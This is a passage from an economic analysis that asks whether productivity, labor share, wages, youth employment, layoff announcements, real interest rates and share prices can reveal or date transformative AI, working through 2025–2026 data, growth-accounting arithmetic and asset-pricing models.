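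A year of 5 percent growth would be even weaker evidence of transformative AI, since the American economy grew by 4.7 percent in 1999. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, with 5.4 percent growth in 2030, would be hard to distinguish from a strong investment boom by GDP alone.

Investment could also drive growth while households gain little. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines but still need people to produce what households consume. Suppose investment is 20 percent of GDP and doubles in a year, while consumption, the other 80 percent, grows by 2 percent. GDP then grows by about 22 percent (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2), enough to pass Nordhaus's threshold.

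## Would productivity, wages and jobs reveal it early?

Confirming a transformation from GDP growth takes years, so forecasters also look for changes that might come sooner. If AI does more of the work, companies should produce more per hour of human labor, workers should receive a smaller share of income, and hiring should weaken first in the jobs that AI does well. American data for 2026 show some sign of each, but all three have other possible causes.

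### Has productivity sped up?

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. In Korinek and colleagues' scenario of substantial change, GDP is growing by 5.4 percent a year at the start of 2030. Hours worked have been growing by less than half a percent a year, so productivity would have to grow by about 5 percent a year. It grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches its average annual growth since 1947.

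Productivity growth can look more dramatic in a single quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives that quarter's growth at an annual rate. But in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly rate for all businesses ranges from −1.0 to 5.2 percent within 2025.

The size of any acceleration in productivity depends on the starting point. From the end of 2019 to mid-2026, productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* starts at the beginning of 2023 and finds growth of 2.7 percent a year through the third quarter of 2025. That starting point inflates the growth rate, because companies had hired heavily in 2022 and output per hour had fallen. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed,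 describes the growth since then as a recovery from that slump.

The upturn began soon after ChatGPT's release, but Morningstar notes that it came before wide use of AI. Only about 4 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods and services in late 2023, Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. Even if those businesses had produced a tenth of all output, each would have needed a 10 percent gain within a year to raise national productivity by 1 percent. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, attributes the upturn to capital spending, restraint in hiring and a decade of ordinary automation.

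Official productivity figures may be somewhat too low. BLS takes output from GDP, so the Nvidia exports missing from GDP are also missing from productivity. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76 percent of GDP, so Epoch AI's 0.3 points of missing GDP growth would mean about 0.4 points of missing productivity growth in the year to mid-2026. Adding that would still leave productivity growth at about half of what the substantial scenario requires.

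### How much of it comes from software?

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, argue that AI is already visible in the productivity statistics. They use growth accounting, which divides productivity growth into parts. Leaving out changes in workers' skills,

labor productivity growth ≈ (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + total factor productivity growth

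Software can contribute through both terms, as companies have more software for each hour of work and the firms that write software become more efficient at it. Productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the later growth (about 1 percentage point a year) and half of the acceleration (about 0.6 points) to software and the research behind it.

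These figures cover all software, not just AI. Bontadini and colleagues chose 2017 because Google researchers that year published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But businesses made little use of such models for most of the following seven years. The calculation shows that software was important to the acceleration, but AI's own contribution was probably much smaller.

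Total factor productivity growth rose from 0.4 to 0.9 percent a year between the same two periods, and software accounted for over 40 percent of that rise. Even the later rate is consistent with the 1.0 percent in Korinek and colleagues' scenario without AI. Total factor productivity is a residual, so any mistake in measuring output, hours or capital ends up in it. It also rises when companies run existing machines for longer.

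### Why measured productivity can fall first

Adopting AI could itself be lowering early productivity figures. The national accounts don't record retraining and reorganization as investment, so productivity looks too low while companies adapt to a new technology and too high once the benefits arrive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, each of whom processes claims worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop processing claims and redesign the work around an AI model. Their time costs $1 million a year and creates an asset worth $2 million. From the third year, all 100 process claims again, and the new method adds $400,000 a year.

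| Year | Recorded output | Growth in recorded output per worker | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0m | – | $10.0m |
| 1 | $9.0m | −10% | $10.0m |
| 2 | $9.0m | 0% | $10.0m |
| 3 | $10.4m | +15.6% | $10.4m |
| 4 | $10.4m | 0% | $10.4m |

True total factor productivity never changes here, since the extra $400,000 is just a 20 percent return on a $2 million asset. The error in each year's growth is

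(rise in income from unrecorded assets − rise in unrecorded investment) ÷ previous year's recorded output

That is (0 − 1.0) ÷ 10.0, or −10 percent, in the first year and (0.4 + 1.0) ÷ 9.0, or 15.6 percent, in the third.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of American total factor productivity would have been 15.9 percent higher by the end of 2017 if the hidden investment that went with computers and software had been counted. Some evidence on AI comes from manufacturing. Goldschlag describes a study by McElheran and colleagues, based on several waves of a Census Bureau survey, which found that AI first lowered labor productivity in factories and later raised it.

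The J-curve makes weak productivity growth hard to interpret, because growth would also be weak if AI weren't very useful. The size of the hidden investment is a partial check. For it to lower measured productivity growth by 1 percentage point in a year, American businesses would have to increase their spending on retraining and reorganization by about $250 billion. Lowering growth by a point again the following year would take a further increase of $250 billion. That is possible, but spending on that scale should be visible in training budgets and consultants' revenue.

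It also weakens the case that AI caused the recent upturn. If companies are still in the early part of the curve, AI should be lowering measured productivity growth.

### Are AI-exposed industries pulling ahead?

National productivity responds to many things besides AI, such as oil prices and hiring cycles. Comparing industries removes some of these effects. If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in industries whose work it can do, so the productivity gap between those industries and the rest should widen.

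Soto and colleagues divide industries into three groups by their exposure to AI and track each group's productivity, measured as real value added per hour. Exposure is high in information, finance, and professional and business services; medium in manufacturing, retail, wholesale trade, education and health; and low in construction, restaurants, transportation and utilities. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed industries, but it did before too, and the gap hasn't clearly widened.

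This is evidence against a large effect by mid-2026. A small effect could still exist, because renting AI through the cloud lowers an industry's measured value added, as in the earlier insurer example. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. A law firm that uses AI to do the same work for a lower fee can therefore appear to produce less. A widening gap wouldn't prove that AI had an effect, since information companies and builders were already following different trends.

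Highfill and Samuels get a more positive result from a statistical model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main version, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. It is also associated with a shift toward younger and less educated workers. The results are less robust when they assume a different date for AI becoming pervasive, although this version suggests that AI saves labor. Because nobody knows the right date, findings that depend on it are weak evidence.

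### From more code to more software

Experiments regularly find that AI makes people much faster at particular tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how much of such a gain can disappear before it reaches customers. They linked records of AI use to the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't.

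Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, and total use didn't rise.

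Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, lower than any in the earlier table of gains from automation. At that elasticity, if coding were half the cost of a release and the other work stayed the same, 180 percent more code would mean only about 24 percent more releases. Unlimited code would mean 26 percent more.

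Programming is one of the occupations that use AI most, so other industries have probably turned even less of their task-level gains into output. The study also suggests that growth in software releases and use would be a better early indicator than coding speed. If both began to rise as fast as commits, human bottlenecks would be limiting output less.

### Labor's share of income

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labor's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent by the start of 2030. The actual share is already at its lowest since BLS data began in 1947, at 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026. But Federal Reserve official Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*,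 shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

An even lower figure came out in late November. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of GDI in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which they average less than half. This figure covers the whole economy and leaves out self-employed people's earnings, whereas the BLS figure covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed. The 3-point difference between them therefore doesn't show that labor's share fell that much in three months.

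BLS's figures also show why the share fell in the second quarter. Labor's share is the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price:

labor share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

At annual rates, hourly pay rose 2.7 percent and productivity rose 1.4 percent, so labor cost per unit of output rose 1.3 percent, while prices rose 7.0 percent. Over one quarter, that gap lowers a labor share of 53.7 percent by about 0.7 points, close to the decline BLS first reported. If prices had risen 2.4 percent, as they did in 2025, the share would have fallen by only about 0.1 points.

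Most of that quarter's decline therefore came from a jump in prices. Daco describes oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer, which raises energy companies' profits without replacing workers. Labor's share would be good evidence of automation only if it kept falling after energy prices had settled, while productivity grew quickly.

### Wages

Productivity rose by 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but real hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent, so on average workers got none of the gain. Inflation explains much of this, since hourly pay rose by 3.7 percent before adjusting for prices.

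Wages are a difficult indicator because transformative AI could raise or lower them. As long as some essential tasks need people, AI that makes everything else abundant raises the value of those tasks, and wages can rise quickly. If machines can do every task, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. Wages could therefore rise for years and then fall.

Average wages also change when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a company has 90 experienced employees who earn $50 an hour and 10 juniors who earn $25, for an average of $47.50. If it stops employing juniors, the average rises about 5 percent, to $50, even though nobody got a raise.

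### Young workers

Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so AI has not put large numbers of people out of work. But an early effect on one group could easily be too small to show in a national average. Economists have looked most closely at early-career workers, because AI can do many of the routine tasks companies give them.

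The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of Americans, and sorted occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it can do. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, adjusting for changes that affected a whole company, such as a fall in its sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were largest where AI tends to automate tasks instead of helping people with them.

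If that group made up 1 percent of all workers, a 13 percent decline in its employment would raise the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if none of those affected found other jobs.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) compared companies instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements. They counted a company as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment at these companies fell relative to other companies, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, without laying more of them off.

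Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Goldschlag cites Lambert and Schindler (2026), who suggest that working from home could explain the pattern. Jobs that people can do at home tend to be ones that AI can do, and juniors may be less useful to an employer when they don't work alongside colleagues in person. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were finishing a hiring surge. Any hiring freeze hurts young people most because fewer of them already have jobs.

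Studies that use the government's monthly household survey have produced conflicting results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found little difference in employment between workers with more and less exposure to AI. Dominski and Lee (2025) found that exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found no unusual change in the mix of occupations. Ozimek and Goldschlag (2026) found that young people without college degrees were struggling as well as graduates, which counts against AI as the explanation because many of those without degrees do physical work.

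The survey covers about 65,000 households, too few to follow 22- to 25-year-old programmers. Its finding of no effect therefore doesn't contradict the payroll study, which has far more data on that group. Separate work by Crane and Soto found that growth in demand for programmers slowed noticeably after ChatGPT's release, as Baily, Byrne and colleagues report in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*.

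AI has probably reduced hiring of juniors in a few occupations, but it is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. A stronger sign of transformation would be a similar decline among experienced workers, or in occupations that nobody does from home.

### What companies report

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. About 18 percent of companies used AI in at least one business function. The figure was 32 percent when weighted by employment, because large companies use AI more. Of the companies using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, two-thirds used it to help people with tasks, and only 2 percent reported reducing employment.

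Yet employment tended to fall at companies that used AI in more functions or invested in it more heavily. Managers may not think of a job they never advertised as a reduction caused by AI. Alternatively, companies that were already shrinking may have turned to AI to cut costs. A correlation from one survey can't separate these explanations.

Adoption figures can give false alarms. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function" instead of only in producing goods and services, and reported use rose from 10 to 17 percent. The consultancy McKinsey found that month that 88 percent of companies used AI, but Baily and colleagues point out that its sample contains many large corporations. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, half of workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it every day.

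### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's latest report, puts cuts attributed to AI at 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, up 160 percent from a year earlier. That is about 13,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off well over 1.5 million people a month.

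Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the firm can't check the reasons companies give for job cuts. A chief executive who has hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data company Lightcast, told the magazine that mass replacement of workers doesn't appear in the labor data.

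AI accounted for 21 percent of announced job cuts in 2026, but that share is high partly because total cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that total cuts fell 41 percent and government cuts fell 92 percent. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 percent.

The monthly figures also depend on a few large companies. Cuts attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold from October, to 20,992 in November, the month Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced more cuts than any other industry, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced more than those in any other state. So Procter & Gamble's plan for the next four years probably explains much of the jump.

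The count can also miss real effects, because a company that stops hiring graduates announces no job cuts. So far, AI seems to have affected young workers through slower hiring.

### How long did electricity and computers take?

Weak effects in 2026 would be normal for an important technology at this stage. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and reached about half only around 1920, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given each machine its own motor and arranged their buildings around the flow of work.

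Companies began buying computers in the early 1950s. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade.

Both delays were about 40 years from first commercial use. The same delay after ChatGPT would put AI's productivity boom in the 2060s. But counting from the microprocessor of 1971 shortens the computer delay to about 25 years, and a 25-year delay after the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning would put the boom around 2037. History is only a rough guide here, because there are so few cases and the estimate depends on which starting date is chosen.

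Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity faster than steam did because it starts from a larger base. A technology's direct contribution to productivity growth is roughly the share of the economy that makes it, multiplied by how fast that sector's productivity grows. Steam engine production took about 100 years to reach 4 percent of GDP, while software already accounts for about that much in some economies. A sector whose productivity grows by 10 percent a year adds 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth if it makes up 4 percent of the economy, but only 0.01 points if it makes up 0.1 percent.

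Even with a large software industry, companies still need time to reorganize, which is the other cause of delay. Soto and colleagues note that moving from a single task to a complete workflow requires reliable and often costly integration with a company's own systems. Electric motors and computers couldn't do any of that reorganizing themselves. An AI system that could learn a whole job the way a new employee does would require much less reorganizing, so forecasters have a reason to expect a shorter delay if they think such systems will arrive soon. If AI remains a tool that people have to fit into their work, the delays for electricity and computers are a better guide.

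## Can interest rates and share prices date it?

A company may need years to reorganize around a new technology, but an investor who expects the technology to succeed can trade the same day. Anyone who buys a 30-year Treasury bond in 2026 has to have some view of the economy in 2056. If enough investors came to expect explosive growth in the 2040s, asset prices would move long before GDP did.

The most useful price for dating transformative AI is the real interest rate, the return on a loan after inflation. The US Treasury sells inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly for periods of up to 30 years.

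### What faster growth would do to interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. In the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected consumption growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, even if their income never changes. A coefficient measures the dislike of uneven consumption by how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If the coefficient is 1, someone who becomes 10 percent richer values an extra dollar about 10 percent less. With impatience of 1 percent and a coefficient of 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent implies a rate of 11 percent.

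| Expected growth a year | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using this rule to forecast transformative AI, which they define as AI that raises growth above 30 percent a year. They note that economists usually put the coefficient between 0.5 and 5. The predicted rate is therefore very uncertain, but at any of these values it is far above normal.

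Expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates. If people think there is a 5 percent chance each year that AI will kill everyone, they have less reason to save for a future they may not see. The extinction risk works like extra impatience, so with 1 percent for ordinary impatience and growth of 2 percent, the rate would be 1 + 5 + 2, or 8 percent. Interest rates are therefore a better gauge than share prices, because rapid growth might raise share prices while extinction risk would lower them.

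Chow and colleagues also find that higher real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were followed by faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecaster surveys from 89 countries support this link between rates and growth, as do changes in growth expectations after important patents. The long-run comparisons rest on little data, since the American series begins in 1999 and by 2022 only about four starting years had a full 20-year outcome. All of the evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth.

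In the online post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 10-year and 30-year US real yields were both only about 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it.

### Why rates might stay low anyway

The rule depends on the consumption of the people who buy safe bonds, and AI's gains might go to others. Suppose the economy grows by 11 percent a year, but typical bond buyers fear for their jobs and expect their consumption to shrink by 1 percent. With a coefficient of 1, the real rate is then 1 − 1, or zero. In Caleb Maresca's full model of this kind, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

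Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reaches the opposite result by assuming that people expect their share of AI's income to depend on how much wealth they hold when transformative AI arrives. They compete to accumulate wealth, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent. Unequal gains from AI could therefore raise or lower interest rates.

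Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In the simplest version of the model, this precautionary saving lowers the rate by half the squared coefficient times the variance of growth. With a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it lowers the rate by 2 points. Expected growth of 10 percent would still imply a rate of 19 percent, so precautionary saving alone could offset the rise in rates from a modest acceleration but not from an explosive one.

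New products are a bigger problem for the rule. In Trammell's string quartet example, people keep finding new things to spend money on, so an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might then not affect interest rates at all, though extinction risk still would.

Rates might also stay low because investors haven't thought about AI, or because those who have can't profit from their forecasts. An investor who expects rates to rise can borrow a 30-year bond and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less. If the bond makes a single payment at the end, each 1-point rise in its yield cuts its price by about 26 percent. But if the yield falls by a point first, the price rises by about 35 percent, and the investor may run out of collateral years before rates go up. Someone who expects human extinction can't collect on the bet afterward. So a few well-informed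 investors may be unable to correct everyone else's mistake.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how Treasury yields move when investors learn something about AI. The July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi track yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and use a regression to separate the effects of releases whose windows overlap.

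They expected investors to learn different things from different releases, so they also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. It was concentrated around the 17 releases that brought forecasts closer and appeared in both inflation-linked and ordinary bonds. By the simple rule, good news about AI should have pushed real yields up.

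The next table gives the probability of moves at least this extreme if releases had no effect. One test compares the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, and the other shifts the yield data forward and backward in time. The probabilities account for the number of bonds that Andrews and Farboodi tested.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
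| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the short window but weaker for the long one. In the first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases that brought forecasts closer, so the pattern isn't confined to the original sample.

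The result still warrants caution. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, and their 61-day windows overlap so much that a typical trading day that year fell into about four of them, which makes it hard to say which release moved yields. One release came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping any one date changes the result little, but dropping certain sets of two or three removes its statistical significance.

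The size of the effect is also hard to believe if it is permanent. Thirty declines of 0.1 points would have lowered the 30-year real yield by 3 points. Yet the yield rose from about 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.75 percent in March 2026, so other forces would have had to push it up by about 4 points. Some of the measured decline was probably temporary or due to chance.

If the result is real, it has several possible explanations:

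- **Investors expected less growth or less risk of an extreme outcome.** With a coefficient of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the annual probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points.
- **Investors expected unequal gains.** This is Maresca's argument. A related one is that wealthy shareholders save most of what they gain, and some of that money goes into bonds.
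- **Treasury bonds looked safer.** The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances. But the cost of insuring against an American default didn't fall in a clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

The result therefore suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show whether they expect AI to speed up growth. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the interpretation further, finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run.

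### Why real yields rose by late 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues first wrote.

| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | About 1.6% | About 1.6% |
| March 31, 2026 | – | 2.75% |
| Mid-August 2026 | – | About 3% |
| December 3, 2026 | 2.93% | 3.31% |

The March figure comes from the Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin called it the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. By August, the yield was near an 18-year high, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The December figures come from a Chinese market report, 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

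**Expected growth.** If higher growth expectations explained the whole rise in the 30-year yield, a coefficient of 1 would mean that investors had raised their forecasts of annual growth by about 1.7 percentage points. That would be a large change, but far short of explosive growth. The true figure is probably much smaller, because other causes clearly contributed to the rise. A Reuters columnist argues that hopes of a long productivity boom are raising estimates of the neutral interest rate, which neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. But those estimates partly follow market rates, so they are weak independent evidence.

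**AI borrowing.** Companies that borrow to build data centers compete with the government for investors' money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first three quarters of 2026, a fifth of what the Treasury raised with its 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds. AMRO, an organization that monitors East Asian economies, studied 14 such deals since 2023 and found that the 10-year real Treasury yield rose about 0.031 percentage points more on the days they were announced than on other days (Newsroom America, *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds*, 2026).

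If all those increases lasted, the 14 deals added 0.43 points, about a third of the rise in the 10-year real yield since the end of 2022. The true effect would be smaller if some of the increases faded. It would be larger if yields also rose before the announcements, which may have happened because investors often see large deals coming. Rindels and Mericle estimate a much smaller effect of 0.05 points on other companies' borrowing costs, which suggests that a third is on the high side.

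**Monetary policy.** The Federal Reserve mainly influences short-term rates, and the 2-year real yield was 2.81 percent on December 3. Investors considered another quarter-point increase on December 9 certain, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). But if the Fed were the only cause, investors would expect real rates to fall once it had brought inflation down. The 10- and 30-year yields imply the opposite. For the 20 years from 2036 to 2056, they imply an average real rate of roughly

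(30 × 3.31 − 10 × 2.93) ÷ 20 = 3.5 percent

This is called a forward rate. It is higher than any of the three yields, so something other than current Fed policy must be keeping it high.

The federal deficit is about 6 percent of GDP a year, or $1.9 trillion, far more than AI companies borrow. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, tries to separate the effects of government borrowing and AI on yields using a fall in AI shares in early November. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the forward rate for years 11 to 20 didn't. Brooks concludes that worries about public debt, rather than AI, are keeping long-term yields high.

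One week is weak evidence, and strong job figures were pushing yields up at the same time. A reader of Brooks's post objected that lower share prices don't mean AI companies will borrow less. Still, in August real yields in Britain and Germany were also around their highest in more than a decade. Robertson quotes a fund manager who thinks defense, energy and infrastructure spending matter more than AI there, which supports Brooks's emphasis on governments.

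**Inflation.** Expected inflation isn't part of a real yield. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that the rise in ordinary yields between February and September was mostly in real rates, so expected inflation doesn't explain much of that rise either. In November, the expected inflation built into 10-year yields fell from 2.36 to 2.15 percent, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026). Inflation matters mainly because it gives the Fed a reason to raise rates.

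AI borrowing probably accounts for up to a third of the rise in the 10-year real yield. The rest can't be divided reliably among the Fed, deficits and expected growth, because these causes affect one another. For example, strong growth encourages the Fed to raise rates, and higher rates increase the deficit.

### Why shares can boom without a transformation

Share prices depend on expected profits and on the rate at which investors discount them. In a simple model,

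share price = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth of payouts)

A share that pays $5, with a discount rate of 7 percent and payouts growing by 3 percent, is worth 5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.03), or $125. Suppose AI raises growth throughout the economy, including the growth of payouts, by 2 points. Under the interest-rate rule, the discount rate rises too. With a coefficient of 1, it rises by the same 2 points and the share is still worth $125. With a coefficient of 0.5, the share price rises to $167. With a coefficient of 2, the price falls to $83, so faster growth can lower share prices.

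Share prices also depend on who captures the gains. If AI companies compete until their prices are close to cost, customers get most of the benefit. Profits can go to companies that are private or don't exist yet, and AI may make some of today's companies obsolete. A transformation could therefore leave the stock market flat. Large moves in share prices can be out of step with economic gains too. Technology shares collapsed in 2000, in the middle of the productivity boom that computers had helped to start, and their earlier rise didn't match the timing of the gains either.

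In late November 2026, the S&P 500 stood at 7,302, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). That is about 90 percent above its level at the end of 2022, even though real yields rose. In the simple model, a discount rate 1.7 points higher would have cut share prices by 30 percent if nothing else had changed, so investors must have raised their profit forecasts a lot or become more willing to take risks. Large AI profits would be enough to justify the higher prices, even if AI did not transform the wider economy.

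Share prices fell twice in 2026 amid opposite worries about AI, which shows how hard such falls are to interpret. In February, shares dropped around the time that a widely read essay imagined AI arriving too soon and replacing office workers within two years. In the November sell-off, Brooks reports, investors worried about stricter rules and permits for data centers, which would slow AI down. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia shares around model releases.

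### Which prices could show a date?

Yields on bonds of different maturities can show when investors expect a transformation. A share price combines the profits of all future years, so it can't distinguish a transformation in 2036 from one in 2046. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2 percent until 2036 and 10 percent after that. With impatience of 1 percent and a coefficient of 1 on growth, the 10-year real yield stays at 3 percent, but the 20-year yield is 7 percent and the 30-year yield 8.3 percent. The forward rate jumps from 3 to 11 percent in 2036, the year investors expect growth to rise.

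The yields of December 2026 show no such jump. They imply forward rates of about 3.0 percent for 2028 to 2036 and 3.5 percent for the two decades after that. But yields wouldn't jump much either if investors thought a transformation was merely possible. A bond's price reflects the average value of its payments across all the futures its buyers consider, and a payment in a future of great abundance adds little to that average. The table shows the forward rate for 2036 to 2056 if investors see some chance of 10 percent growth throughout those years and otherwise expect 2 percent.

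| Chance of 10 percent growth | Forward real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 11% |

If the rate without AI were 3 percent and nothing else affected it, a forward rate of 3.5 percent would match a chance of explosive growth of about 12 percent. If the rate without AI were 2.5 percent, the chance would be about 22 percent, but deficits could just as easily explain the whole difference. Under the standard rule, current yields are therefore strong evidence against confidently expecting explosive growth, but weak evidence against a one-in-five chance of it. Halperin adds that even an expected rise in growth to 5 percent would be hard to detect.

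Options would be better at revealing such minority views. Before discounting, a contract that paid $100 if the 10-year real yield exceeded 8 percent in 2036 would be worth about $1 if investors saw a 1 percent chance of that, and about $20 if they saw a 20 percent chance. Contracts with different end dates would show when investors thought the change might come. The contracts would have to be based on real yields, since inflation could push nominal yields above 8 percent. Their prices would still understate the probability if buyers expected to be dead or too rich to need the money when the contracts paid out.

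Relative prices could help to separate the effect of expected AI from the effects of deficits and Fed policy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected transformative AGI, assets that it could replace should become cheaper, while AI assets and whatever AI needs to operate should become more expensive. Investors could compare chipmakers and power producers with companies whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. A general rise in interest rates would affect both groups, so much of it would cancel out. To estimate dates, they could use dividend futures, which pay out a company's or an index's dividends for a single year. If 2035 dividends became much more expensive relative to 2030 dividends for AI's suppliers but not for other companies, that would suggest that investors expected the large profits to begin between those years.

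## Do figures from inside the AI industry move first?

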